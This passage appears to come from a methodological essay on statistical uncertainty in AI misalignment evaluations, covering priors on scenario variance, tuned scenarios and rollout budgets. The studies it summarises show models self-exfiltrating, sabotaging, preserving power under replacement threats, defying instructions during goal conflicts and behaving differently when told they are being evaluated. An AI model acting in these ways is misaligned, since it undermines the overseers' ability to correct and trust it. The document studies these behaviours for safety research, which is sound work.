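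The largest suite is less suitable. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, tested 24 models on 904 conversations and had another model score each one from 1 to 5, counting a 4 or 5 as a pass. Pass rates ranged from 42.8% to 90.0%. With the individual scores, an analyst could fit the kind of model that produced the 1.31 and estimate the difficulty that the 24 models share. Separating one model's scenario differences from its run-to-run noise would require several runs per scenario.

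The 904 scenarios also cover 37 behaviours, from jailbreaks to long-term sabotage, with about 24 scenarios for each. A single tau for the whole suite would mix differences between behaviours with differences between scenarios for the same behaviour, and only the second kind matters to someone studying sabotage. The scenarios don't come in pairs with and without a manipulation, so the suite can't supply a prior for effects.

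### Testing a prior by simulation

Few people have an opinion about whether tau is 0.5 or 1, but many can judge whether a set of misbehaviour rates looks realistic. An analyst can therefore test a prior by simulating data from it:

1. Draw a tau from the prior.
2. Draw a deviation for each scenario from a normal distribution with that tau.
3. Add the deviations to a typical log-odds and convert the results to rates.
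4. Repeat a few thousand times and look at the rates.

The next table does this for half-normal priors, with a typical rate of 35%, as for Gemini. The third column applies the same deviations to effects. A factor of 3 means that 95% of scenarios have an odds ratio within a factor of three of the typical one. The last column gives the probability that six scenarios would have an S of at least 1.79, to compare the prior with real data.

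| Prior scale | Range of 95% of scenario rates | Factor for effects | Probability of Gemini's S or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 25% to 47% | 1.6 | below 0.001% |
| 0.5 | 15% to 62% | 3.0 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 6% to 83% | 8.8 | 8% |
| 2 | 0.7% to 98% | 78 | 32% |

For rates, only the two tighter priors conflict with the data. For effects, a scale of 2 looks absurdly wide, because it would allow a threat that typically doubles the odds of misbehaviour to multiply them by 156 in one scenario and divide them by 39 in another. Scales of 0.5 and 1 are both defensible, but the choice between them matters, as the four-effect example showed.

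An analyst can combine a tight prior with a loose one instead of choosing between them. Röver and colleagues describe such mixtures as a safeguard for when past data may not be relevant. Suppose the mixture gives 80% weight to a half-normal with scale 0.5 and 20% to one with scale 2. Updating on Gemini's six rates raises the loose component's weight from 20% to 84%, without the analyst having to change the prior.

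With the four effects used earlier (1.6, 1.1, 2.0 and 0.1), the same weight rises only from 20% to 23%. Data from four scenarios can show that a prior is badly wrong but can't distinguish between two plausible ones, so passing such a check is weak support for a prior. Changing the prior after a failed check uses the data twice, so a team that does this should also report the original result.

### Scenarios tuned to produce misbehaviour

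A prior from a benchmark may not apply to the best-known misalignment scenarios, because their designers kept rewriting them until a model misbehaved, and nobody tuned the benchmark's scenarios this way.

Benchmark designers also select their scenarios, so the contrast is weaker than it sounds. Ariel and Laban redesigned any scenario that didn't produce the failure they were studying in at least one frontier model. Petrova and Burden filtered machine-written scenarios for difficulty as well as realism, and included some deliberately adversarial ones. But the degree of selection, which affects tau, surely differs.

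As a rough illustration, suppose a team discards every draft with below-average log-odds for the model it is tuning on. The standard deviation of the remaining scenarios falls by 40%, so a tau of 1.31 becomes 0.79. For a second model, whose scenario deviations have a correlation of 0.5 with the first model's, it falls by only 8%. A benchmark prior could therefore be too wide for the model the team tuned on and about right for other models. If the team also selects for a large difference between the threat and no-threat conditions, the spread of effects shrinks in the same way.

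The main harm from a prior that is somewhat too wide is lower precision. Röver and colleagues recommend erring toward a wider prior, since underestimating heterogeneity usually does more harm than overestimating it. The objection applies more strongly to the average. In the same example, discarding the below-average drafts raises the tuned model's average by 1.05 in log-odds, which would turn a typical rate of 20% into 42%, and no prior on tau can correct that shift.

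## What misalignment evaluations have done, and what more scenarios would buy

No prior can undo the effect of selecting scenarios by their outcomes, so a team has to limit that selection while building the scenarios. Järviniemi and colleagues tried to do this in *Propensity Inference*, the UK AI Security Institute study that supplied the Gemini rates used earlier. Models typically never misbehaved in the first drafts of the scenarios, so the researchers had to rework them until some models did. They tested each change on randomly chosen models and random combinations of threats, goals and instructions, and aimed for changes that raised the average rate of misbehavior.

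Järviniemi and colleagues explain that if a team keeps rewriting a scenario that contains a threat until the model misbehaves, deleting the threat will probably lower the misbehavior rate even if the threat is irrelevant, because the team tuned the wording only for the version that had one. The researchers' own precaution against this was incomplete, since they included a goal conflict in 75% of rollouts and a threat in 75%. Their tuning therefore responded more to those conditions, which could exaggerate the effects of both.

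### 628,653 rollouts from six scenarios

The study ran 23 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in the 11 environments introduced earlier, which are versions of six base scenarios. The email-agent scenario has three versions, as does the power-preservation scenario, in which an assistant filters a chief executive's messages. The self-exfiltration scenario, in which an AI reviews security alerts, has two, and the other three scenarios have one each.

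In each rollout, software independently picked a value for each of 12 factors. Six of the factors are "strategic", meaning they should matter to an AI pursuing its own goals. The table's last column gives the number of base scenarios in which each factor varied.

| Factor | What it changes | Base scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Goal instruction | Whether the system prompt gives the AI a goal | 5 |
| Goal conflict | Whether the company's goals clash with the AI's | 4 |
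| Threat | Whether the AI faces replacement or restriction | 4 |
| Oversight | Whether a human will review its actions | 5 |
| Efficacy | Whether misbehaving would achieve anything | 6 |
| Reasoning privacy | Whether humans can supposedly read its reasoning | 6 |
| Anti-misalignment instruction | Whether the prompt forbids acting against human intent | 6 |
| Independence instruction | Whether the prompt encourages acting alone | 6 |
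| Reasoning instruction | How the prompt tells the AI to think | 6 |
| Filler | How much irrelevant material surrounds the task | 5 |
| Date | When the story takes place | 6 |
| Reasoning tag | The label for the AI's written reasoning | 6 |

This design uses rollouts efficiently because each one provides evidence about every factor that varies in its scenario. An environment with all 12 factors has about 7.4 million possible combinations, so few rollouts share the same prompt. But a study with hundreds of thousands of different prompts can still have only six scenarios.

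Goal instructions, goal conflicts, anti-misalignment instructions and independence instructions had the largest effects. To compare the two groups of factors, Järviniemi and colleagues measured how much better a regression predicted behaviour with the strategic factors (A), with the non-strategic ones (B) and with both (C), relative to a regression with neither. The strategic share is then

(A - B + C) / (2C)

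which averages the gain from adding the strategic factors first and the gain from adding them last. For most of the 17 models with enough data, the share fell between 30% and 70%.

### One effect for all environments

The regression for model M in environment E is

log-odds = b_ME + c_1(F_1) + … + c_12(F_12)

Here b_ME is the intercept (baseline) for each pair of model and environment, and c_i is the effect of factor i. The regression uses the same c_i for every environment, except that it sets the effect to zero in environments that don't vary that factor.

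The intercepts have a normal prior with mean -3 and standard deviation 3, which puts 95% of baseline rates between about 0.01% and 95%. Because that standard deviation is fixed in advance, the model doesn't estimate how much baselines vary, and with this many rollouts the intercepts are practically fixed effects. Each value of each factor has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For a factor with two values, the difference between them has a prior standard deviation of 1.41, which gives a 95% prior probability that the odds change by at most 16-fold in either direction. This prior covers the size of the effect, and the model needs no prior for how much the effect varies between environments because it assumes no variation.

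Järviniemi and colleagues had in mind a more principled model, in which effects vary by environment. It would add a tau for each of the 12 factors. For goal conflict and threat, it would have to estimate tau from four base scenarios, and the upper end of a 95% interval would be 3.7 times S. The model would need many more environments, and the main obstacle to building them was finding situations in which all 12 factors made sense at once.

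Järviniemi and colleagues did stop base scenarios with several versions from dominating. They weighted each environment by 1/√n, where n is the number of versions of its base scenario, so three versions count for 1.73 scenarios in total and two versions for 1.41. They call this reweighting somewhat unprincipled but better than letting sample counts set the weights.

Whether 1.73 is too much depends on how similar the versions are. If two versions of a scenario have correlation rho, n versions are worth

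n / (1 + (n-1)·rho)

scenarios. The square-root rule is right for three versions if rho is 0.37, and for two if rho is 0.41. For Gemini's baseline rates, rho is about 0.9, so three versions are worth less than 1.1 scenarios. Effects could be less similar than baselines, but there is some evidence that they aren't. Järviniemi and colleagues expected the strategic share to differ between the two security-alert environments, and it was almost the same. It was extremely different for GPU procurement and the message-filtering scenario, which have similar themes and structure.

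### The GPU procurement environment

In the GPU procurement scenario, a manager asks an assistant to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and failing to send it counts as misbehavior. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to send the email in 1,326 of 2,498 rollouts. It almost never failed when there was no goal conflict, so its failure rate with a conflict must have been about 71%. Even if the rate without a conflict was as high as 1%, the conflict raised the log-odds of failure by 5.5, which multiplies the odds by about 240. An effect that large is nearly four standard deviations from the center of the prior.

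The regression combines this effect with much smaller ones. An environment's influence on a common effect is roughly its weight times p·(1-p), where p is the model's misbehavior rate there, so an environment where the model never misbehaves has no influence. If each environment's total weight follows the square-root rule, GPU procurement supplies about half the information on goal conflict for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and about four fifths for Claude Opus 4.5, which rarely misbehaved elsewhere.

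The most consistent trend Järviniemi and colleagues found was that more capable models are more sensitive to goal conflict. They then reran the analysis without their four most ambiguous environments, one of which was GPU procurement. The effects of goal instructions and goal conflicts shrank greatly for the more capable half of the models and hardly changed for the less capable half. They attribute the change mainly to the GPU environment.

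The study's intervals show that goal conflict increased unsanctioned behaviour on average across these environments, given the weights. They don't show that the increase was similar in each one, because the statistical model assumes it was. They also don't show that sensitivity rises with capability in scenarios generally. Having 23 models doesn't help with that, because all 23 were tested on the same four scenarios in which goal conflict varied.

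An interval for scenarios in general would be far wider. Suppose, for illustration, that the conflict raises the log-odds by 0.7 in three scenarios and by 5.5 in the GPU scenario. The average is 1.9 and S is 2.4, so the t interval runs from -1.9 to 5.7. It includes zero even though every effect is positive, because the one extreme effect raises S more than it raises the average. The direction of the effect is easier to establish than its size, and Järviniemi and colleagues found the direction highly consistent for goal conflict. But even if the effect were positive in all four scenarios, the 95% lower confidence limit for the share of scenarios with a positive effect would be only 47%.

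Leaving out each base scenario in turn would show, without new data, whether the results depend heavily on any one of them. Finding out whether the GPU scenario is unusual or one of many like it would require more scenarios.

### Few rollouts per task, or few tasks

Järviniemi and colleagues fitted their regressions with software described in *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), which also comes from the UK AI Security Institute. The software fits Bayesian hierarchical models to evaluation data with several levels, such as repeated attempts at questions grouped by topic. Luettgau and colleagues recommend such models particularly when data are scarce, and state that the models can handle a dataset of any size.

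They use "scarce data" to mean fewer than about 20 data points per evaluation. Partial pooling helps much less with a shortage of tasks than with a shortage of data points. The table compares two ways to allocate 400 rollouts, again with a tau of 1.5 in log-odds and a typical rate of 20%.

| | 40 tasks, 10 rollouts each | 4 tasks, 100 rollouts each |
|---|---|---|
| Within-task error (s) | 0.79 | 0.25 |
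| Weight of the overall average in each task's estimate | 22% | 3% |
| Standard error of the average over tasks | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Half-width of the 95% interval for that average | 0.54 | 2.4 |

A hierarchical model can estimate tau from the data when there are 40 tasks and use it to improve the 40 noisy task estimates, but with only four tasks, pooling changes little and the results depend much more on the prior on tau.

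*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example with three tasks, one of which has few questions. A bootstrap interval for the difference between two models runs from -0.059 to 0.010, which includes zero, so it fails to detect a real difference. A hierarchical model with prior information about performance on the tasks reduces the noise from the task with few questions. This works because the goal is to estimate average accuracy on those three tasks, whereas an estimate for a fourth task would depend on tau.

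*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a 2026 conference paper that also features *HiBayES*, compares four methods: intervals that treat all results as independent, a bootstrap of single items, a bootstrap of whole clusters, and hierarchical Bayesian models. The methods that ignored the data's structure gave biased estimates and could produce spurious differences between models. The cluster bootstrap accounted for the structure, but its estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical models' estimates of how reasoning affects performance were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

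Stability is a good reason to prefer hierarchical models to the cluster bootstrap, which also gives intervals that are too narrow when there are few clusters. But a prior stabilizes estimates by pulling them toward the same value whatever the data, which makes them more accurate only if that value is about right.

A bootstrap can work well when it resamples enough scenarios at the right level. D'Oro and colleagues tested agents in simulated phone apps. They resample scenarios within each app, then variations of the app's data and appearance, then rollouts. With about 26 scenarios per app, the resulting interval is around 2% too narrow. They don't resample the 15 apps, so the interval covers new scenarios in the same apps but not new apps.

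Even 20 items can be too few to estimate variances well. In *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) tested whether models behave differently when a prompt describes a request as part of a safety evaluation. They used 20 items, each a pair of prompts, and collected 840 responses per model. They left random effects out of their main regression because 20 items identify the variances only weakly, and they plan to add random effects when they have 480 items.

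By the chi-square calculation, 20 scenarios should be enough to estimate tau to within about 16%, but this assumes that every item is informative, and items on which a model almost never misbehaves provide little information. For Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, calling the request an evaluation instead of a live conversation lowered harmful compliance on six items, raised it on none and made no difference on 14. A single item produced 29 of the 48 harmful responses. The p-value of 0.024 therefore depends on only six items, and an exact sign-flip test on those six gives 0.031, the lowest value possible with six items.

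### Three scenarios that ranked models differently

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tests nine models on three dilemmas. In the first, an agent monitoring a chemical plant can stop a leak without waiting for legal approval. In the second, a support agent can sell a confused elderly customer an upgrade. In the third, an agent at a financial company can answer a question about data policy or just link to the policy.

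Libert and colleagues score whether a model's choices stay the same when the wording changes, move in one direction as the stakes rise, avoid a near 50/50 split, and match the obvious option once everyone involved agrees on it. They don't say which choice is right. The overall score is the geometric mean of the four scores, with a maximum of 1. Each model had 3,500 rollouts per scenario, or 10,500 in total.

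Libert and colleagues conclude that a model's standing on one scenario doesn't predict its standing on another. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the chemical leak and 0.21 on the data policy, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.60 and 0.81. Across the nine models, scores on the leak and the data policy correlate at -0.58, scores on the leak and the upgrade at 0.38, and scores on the data policy and the upgrade at -0.34.

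With nine models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 in size to be significant, so none of the three is clearly different from zero. A useful relationship is still possible, since the interval for the correlation of 0.38 runs from about -0.4 to 0.8. It is safest not to assume that a good score in one scenario carries over to another.

The averages are even less informative about scenarios in general. Kimi K2.6 has the highest average (0.75) and GPT-5.4 the lowest (0.53). Kimi leads by 0.28, 0.39 and 0.00 in the three scenarios, for an average of 0.22 with a t interval from -0.28 to 0.72. After 21,000 rollouts, we still can't tell which of the two would do better across similar dilemmas. Libert and colleagues warn that three scenarios are a small sample and say they don't aim to rank models.

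### Spending a fixed number of rollouts

If scenarios cost nothing to write, the most precise average would come from running each one once. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, derive this for benchmarks scored by other language models. Let N be the total number of rollouts, n the number per scenario and sigma² the variance from a single rollout, so that J = N/n and s² = sigma²/n. Leaving out the effects of the judges, the variance of the average is

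(tau² + sigma²/n) / (N/n) = (n·tau² + sigma²) / N

For a given N, this rises linearly with n, so it is lowest when n is 1. Writing another scenario is better than repeating one unless tau is zero, when the two are equally good.

Estimating tau is different, because one rollout per scenario isn't enough to separate tau from s. The table shows 300 rollouts spread over different numbers of scenarios, with the usual tau of 1.5 and rate of 20%. The last column gives the typical error in the estimate of tau², as a share of the true value. The calculation treats rollouts as continuous measurements, so the rows with few rollouts per scenario are only rough approximations.

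| Scenarios | Rollouts in each | Standard error of the average | Typical error in tau² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 0.88 | 103% |
| 6 | 50 | 0.63 | 67% |
| 15 | 20 | 0.41 | 43% |
| 30 | 10 | 0.31 | 34% |
| 75 | 4 | 0.23 | 29% |
| 150 | 2 | 0.19 | 32% |
| 300 | 1 | 0.17 | no estimate |

Around four rollouts per scenario is best for estimating tau here, and anything from two to ten is nearly as good. You would need more rollouts if tau were smaller or the behaviour rarer.

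Scenarios do cost something. If writing one costs C times as much as a rollout, the most precise average for a given budget comes from

n = √(C · sigma² / tau²)

rollouts per scenario. In the example, sigma² is 6.25 and tau² is 2.25, so the usual 100 rollouts are the best choice when a scenario costs 3,600 times as much as a rollout. At five cents per rollout, that is $180, a plausible price for a few hours of careful writing. Running 100 rollouts per scenario can therefore be sensible. The mistake is to stop at three scenarios and spend the rest of the budget on thousands more rollouts.

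When an evaluation groups its tasks into domains, whether to treat the tasks or the domains as the sample depends on the claim. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, compared a model before and after further training on about 100 tasks in each of five business domains, such as booking and retail. The success rate rose by 9.3, 8.6, 8.8, 3.9 and 14.5 percentage points, with errors of about one point each. The average gain is 9.0 points, with an interval of about 8 to 10 if the tasks are the sample and 4 to 14 if the five domains are. A forecast for a sixth domain runs from -2 to 20. Milletarì and Kundu note that the same variance formula applies at each level, but warn that it assumes independent tasks and that more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

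More scenarios can't correct a judge's bias either. Zhu and colleagues had five models rate answers to 80 questions from 1 to 10, and found that differences between the judges accounted for over 94% of the variance in a benchmark score based on one judge. Leniency matters a lot in such ratings. Judges probably agree more about whether an agent sent an email, but a team that adds scenarios should check that they do.

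### How many scenarios are enough

When s is negligible, the typical relative error of S as an estimate of tau is about

1 / √(2·(J-1))

Setting this to 25% gives J = 9, and setting it to 10% gives J = 51. The percentages are single standard errors, so the 95% intervals are wider. The next table gives all widths in units of S.

| Scenarios | Typical error in S | 95% interval for tau | Half-width for the average | Half-width for a new scenario |
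|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 46% | 0.52 to 6.3 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 31% | 0.62 to 2.5 | 1.05 | 2.8 |
| 9 | 25% | 0.68 to 1.9 | 0.77 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 16% | 0.76 to 1.5 | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| 51 | 10% | 0.84 to 1.24 | 0.28 | 2.0 |

Going from three scenarios to nine narrows the interval for the average by more than two thirds and the forecast interval for a new scenario by half. With more than nine, the estimate of the average keeps getting more precise, but the forecast hardly improves because most of its remaining width is real variation between scenarios. A team that wants to know whether threats matter on average can justify writing 50 scenarios, but once a team has about ten, it would do better to find out why scenarios differ if it wants to predict the result in a new one.

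### Variants of one scenario

Paraphrasing looks like an easy way to get from three scenarios to 15. Libert and colleagues wrote five versions of each dilemma, all with the same morally relevant facts and numbers. At one level of stakes, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate still differed by 99 percentage points between versions. Eight of the nine models had at least one difference of more than 50 points.

One might conclude that a paraphrase is as good as a new scenario, since it can change behaviour just as much. But five versions of the chemical leak all have the leak in common, and so they share the same u_j. Writing omega for the standard deviation between versions of a scenario, the variance of the average over J scenarios with K versions each is

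(tau² + omega²/K) / J

if each version has many rollouts. More versions reduce only the omega term. The table uses a tau of 1.5 and an omega of 1.

| Prompts written | Standard error of the average | Half-width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 scenarios, 1 version each | 1.04 | 4.5 |
| 3 scenarios, 5 versions each | 0.90 | 3.9 |
| 15 scenarios, 1 version each | 0.47 | 1.0 |

Counting the 15 paraphrases in the second row as 15 scenarios would give a standard error of about 0.42 and a half-width of 0.9, less than a quarter of the correct half-width. Those 15 prompts provide about as much information as four scenarios, according to the formula for correlated versions.

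Paraphrases are still useful because, with only one version, a team can't tell whether a scenario's rate reflects the situation or the wording. Libert and colleagues estimate the variation between versions by subtracting rollout noise from the observed spread, just as an analyst subtracts s² from S² to estimate tau². If that variation is large, a single version gives a poor estimate even of its own scenario's rate. Two or three versions of each scenario are a reasonable check, and the analysis should include them as a level between scenarios and rollouts.

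### Machine-written scenarios

Language models can now write the scenarios too, which can make them much cheaper. If a scenario costs 50 cents, as much as ten rollouts, the formula above gives an optimum of about five rollouts per scenario instead of 100.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that generates and scores test scenarios. A researcher describes a behaviour, one model invents situations that might produce it, another plays the user and simulates the software, and a judge scores the result from 1 to 10. Gupta and colleagues took a few days to build suites of 100 rollouts for each of four behaviours, including self-preservation and sabotage. A hundred independent scenarios would be enough to estimate tau to within about 7%.

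A suite can have more rollouts than scenarios. With *Bloom*'s diversity setting at 0.2, a suite of 50 contains ten base scenarios with five versions each. J is then 10, and tau is known to within about 24%, whereas 50 separate scenarios would give 10%.

Gupta and colleagues repeat each suite three times and report the standard deviation across repetitions, which was generally low. This is a better error bar than one from rerunning fixed prompts, because each repetition can produce new scenarios, but the scenarios all come from the same generator with the same instructions. When Gupta and colleagues asked different models for politically charged questions, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral ones, while Grok 4's leaned further toward one party than any other model's. The model that plays the user also affects the results. In one test, the gap between a model with a planted quirk and a normal one was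 about six points when Claude Opus 4.1 played the user and one point when GPT-5 did.

Generators are therefore another level of variation, and a team usually has only one. Suppose averages differ between generators with a standard deviation of 0.5, and scenarios from the same generator differ with a standard deviation of 1.5. The average of a hundred scenarios from one generator then appears to have a standard error of 0.15, but its standard error as an estimate for machine-written scenarios in general is 0.52. Taking 25 scenarios from each of four generators reduces this to 0.29. The analyst would still have only four generators, and so three degrees of freedom, for estimating the variation between generators.

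A causal claim also requires running each scenario with and without the threat, keeping everything else unchanged. *Bloom*'s simulated user adapts to the model's replies, so two such conversations can differ for reasons unrelated to the threat. *Bloom* can instead use fixed single-turn prompts, which avoid this problem but limit it to simpler situations. Järviniemi and colleagues likewise expect simulated environments to require far fewer resources than hand-built ones but to be less structured and possibly of lower quality. A team could use a few carefully built scenarios to establish that an effect is real and many simulated ones to measure how much it varies.
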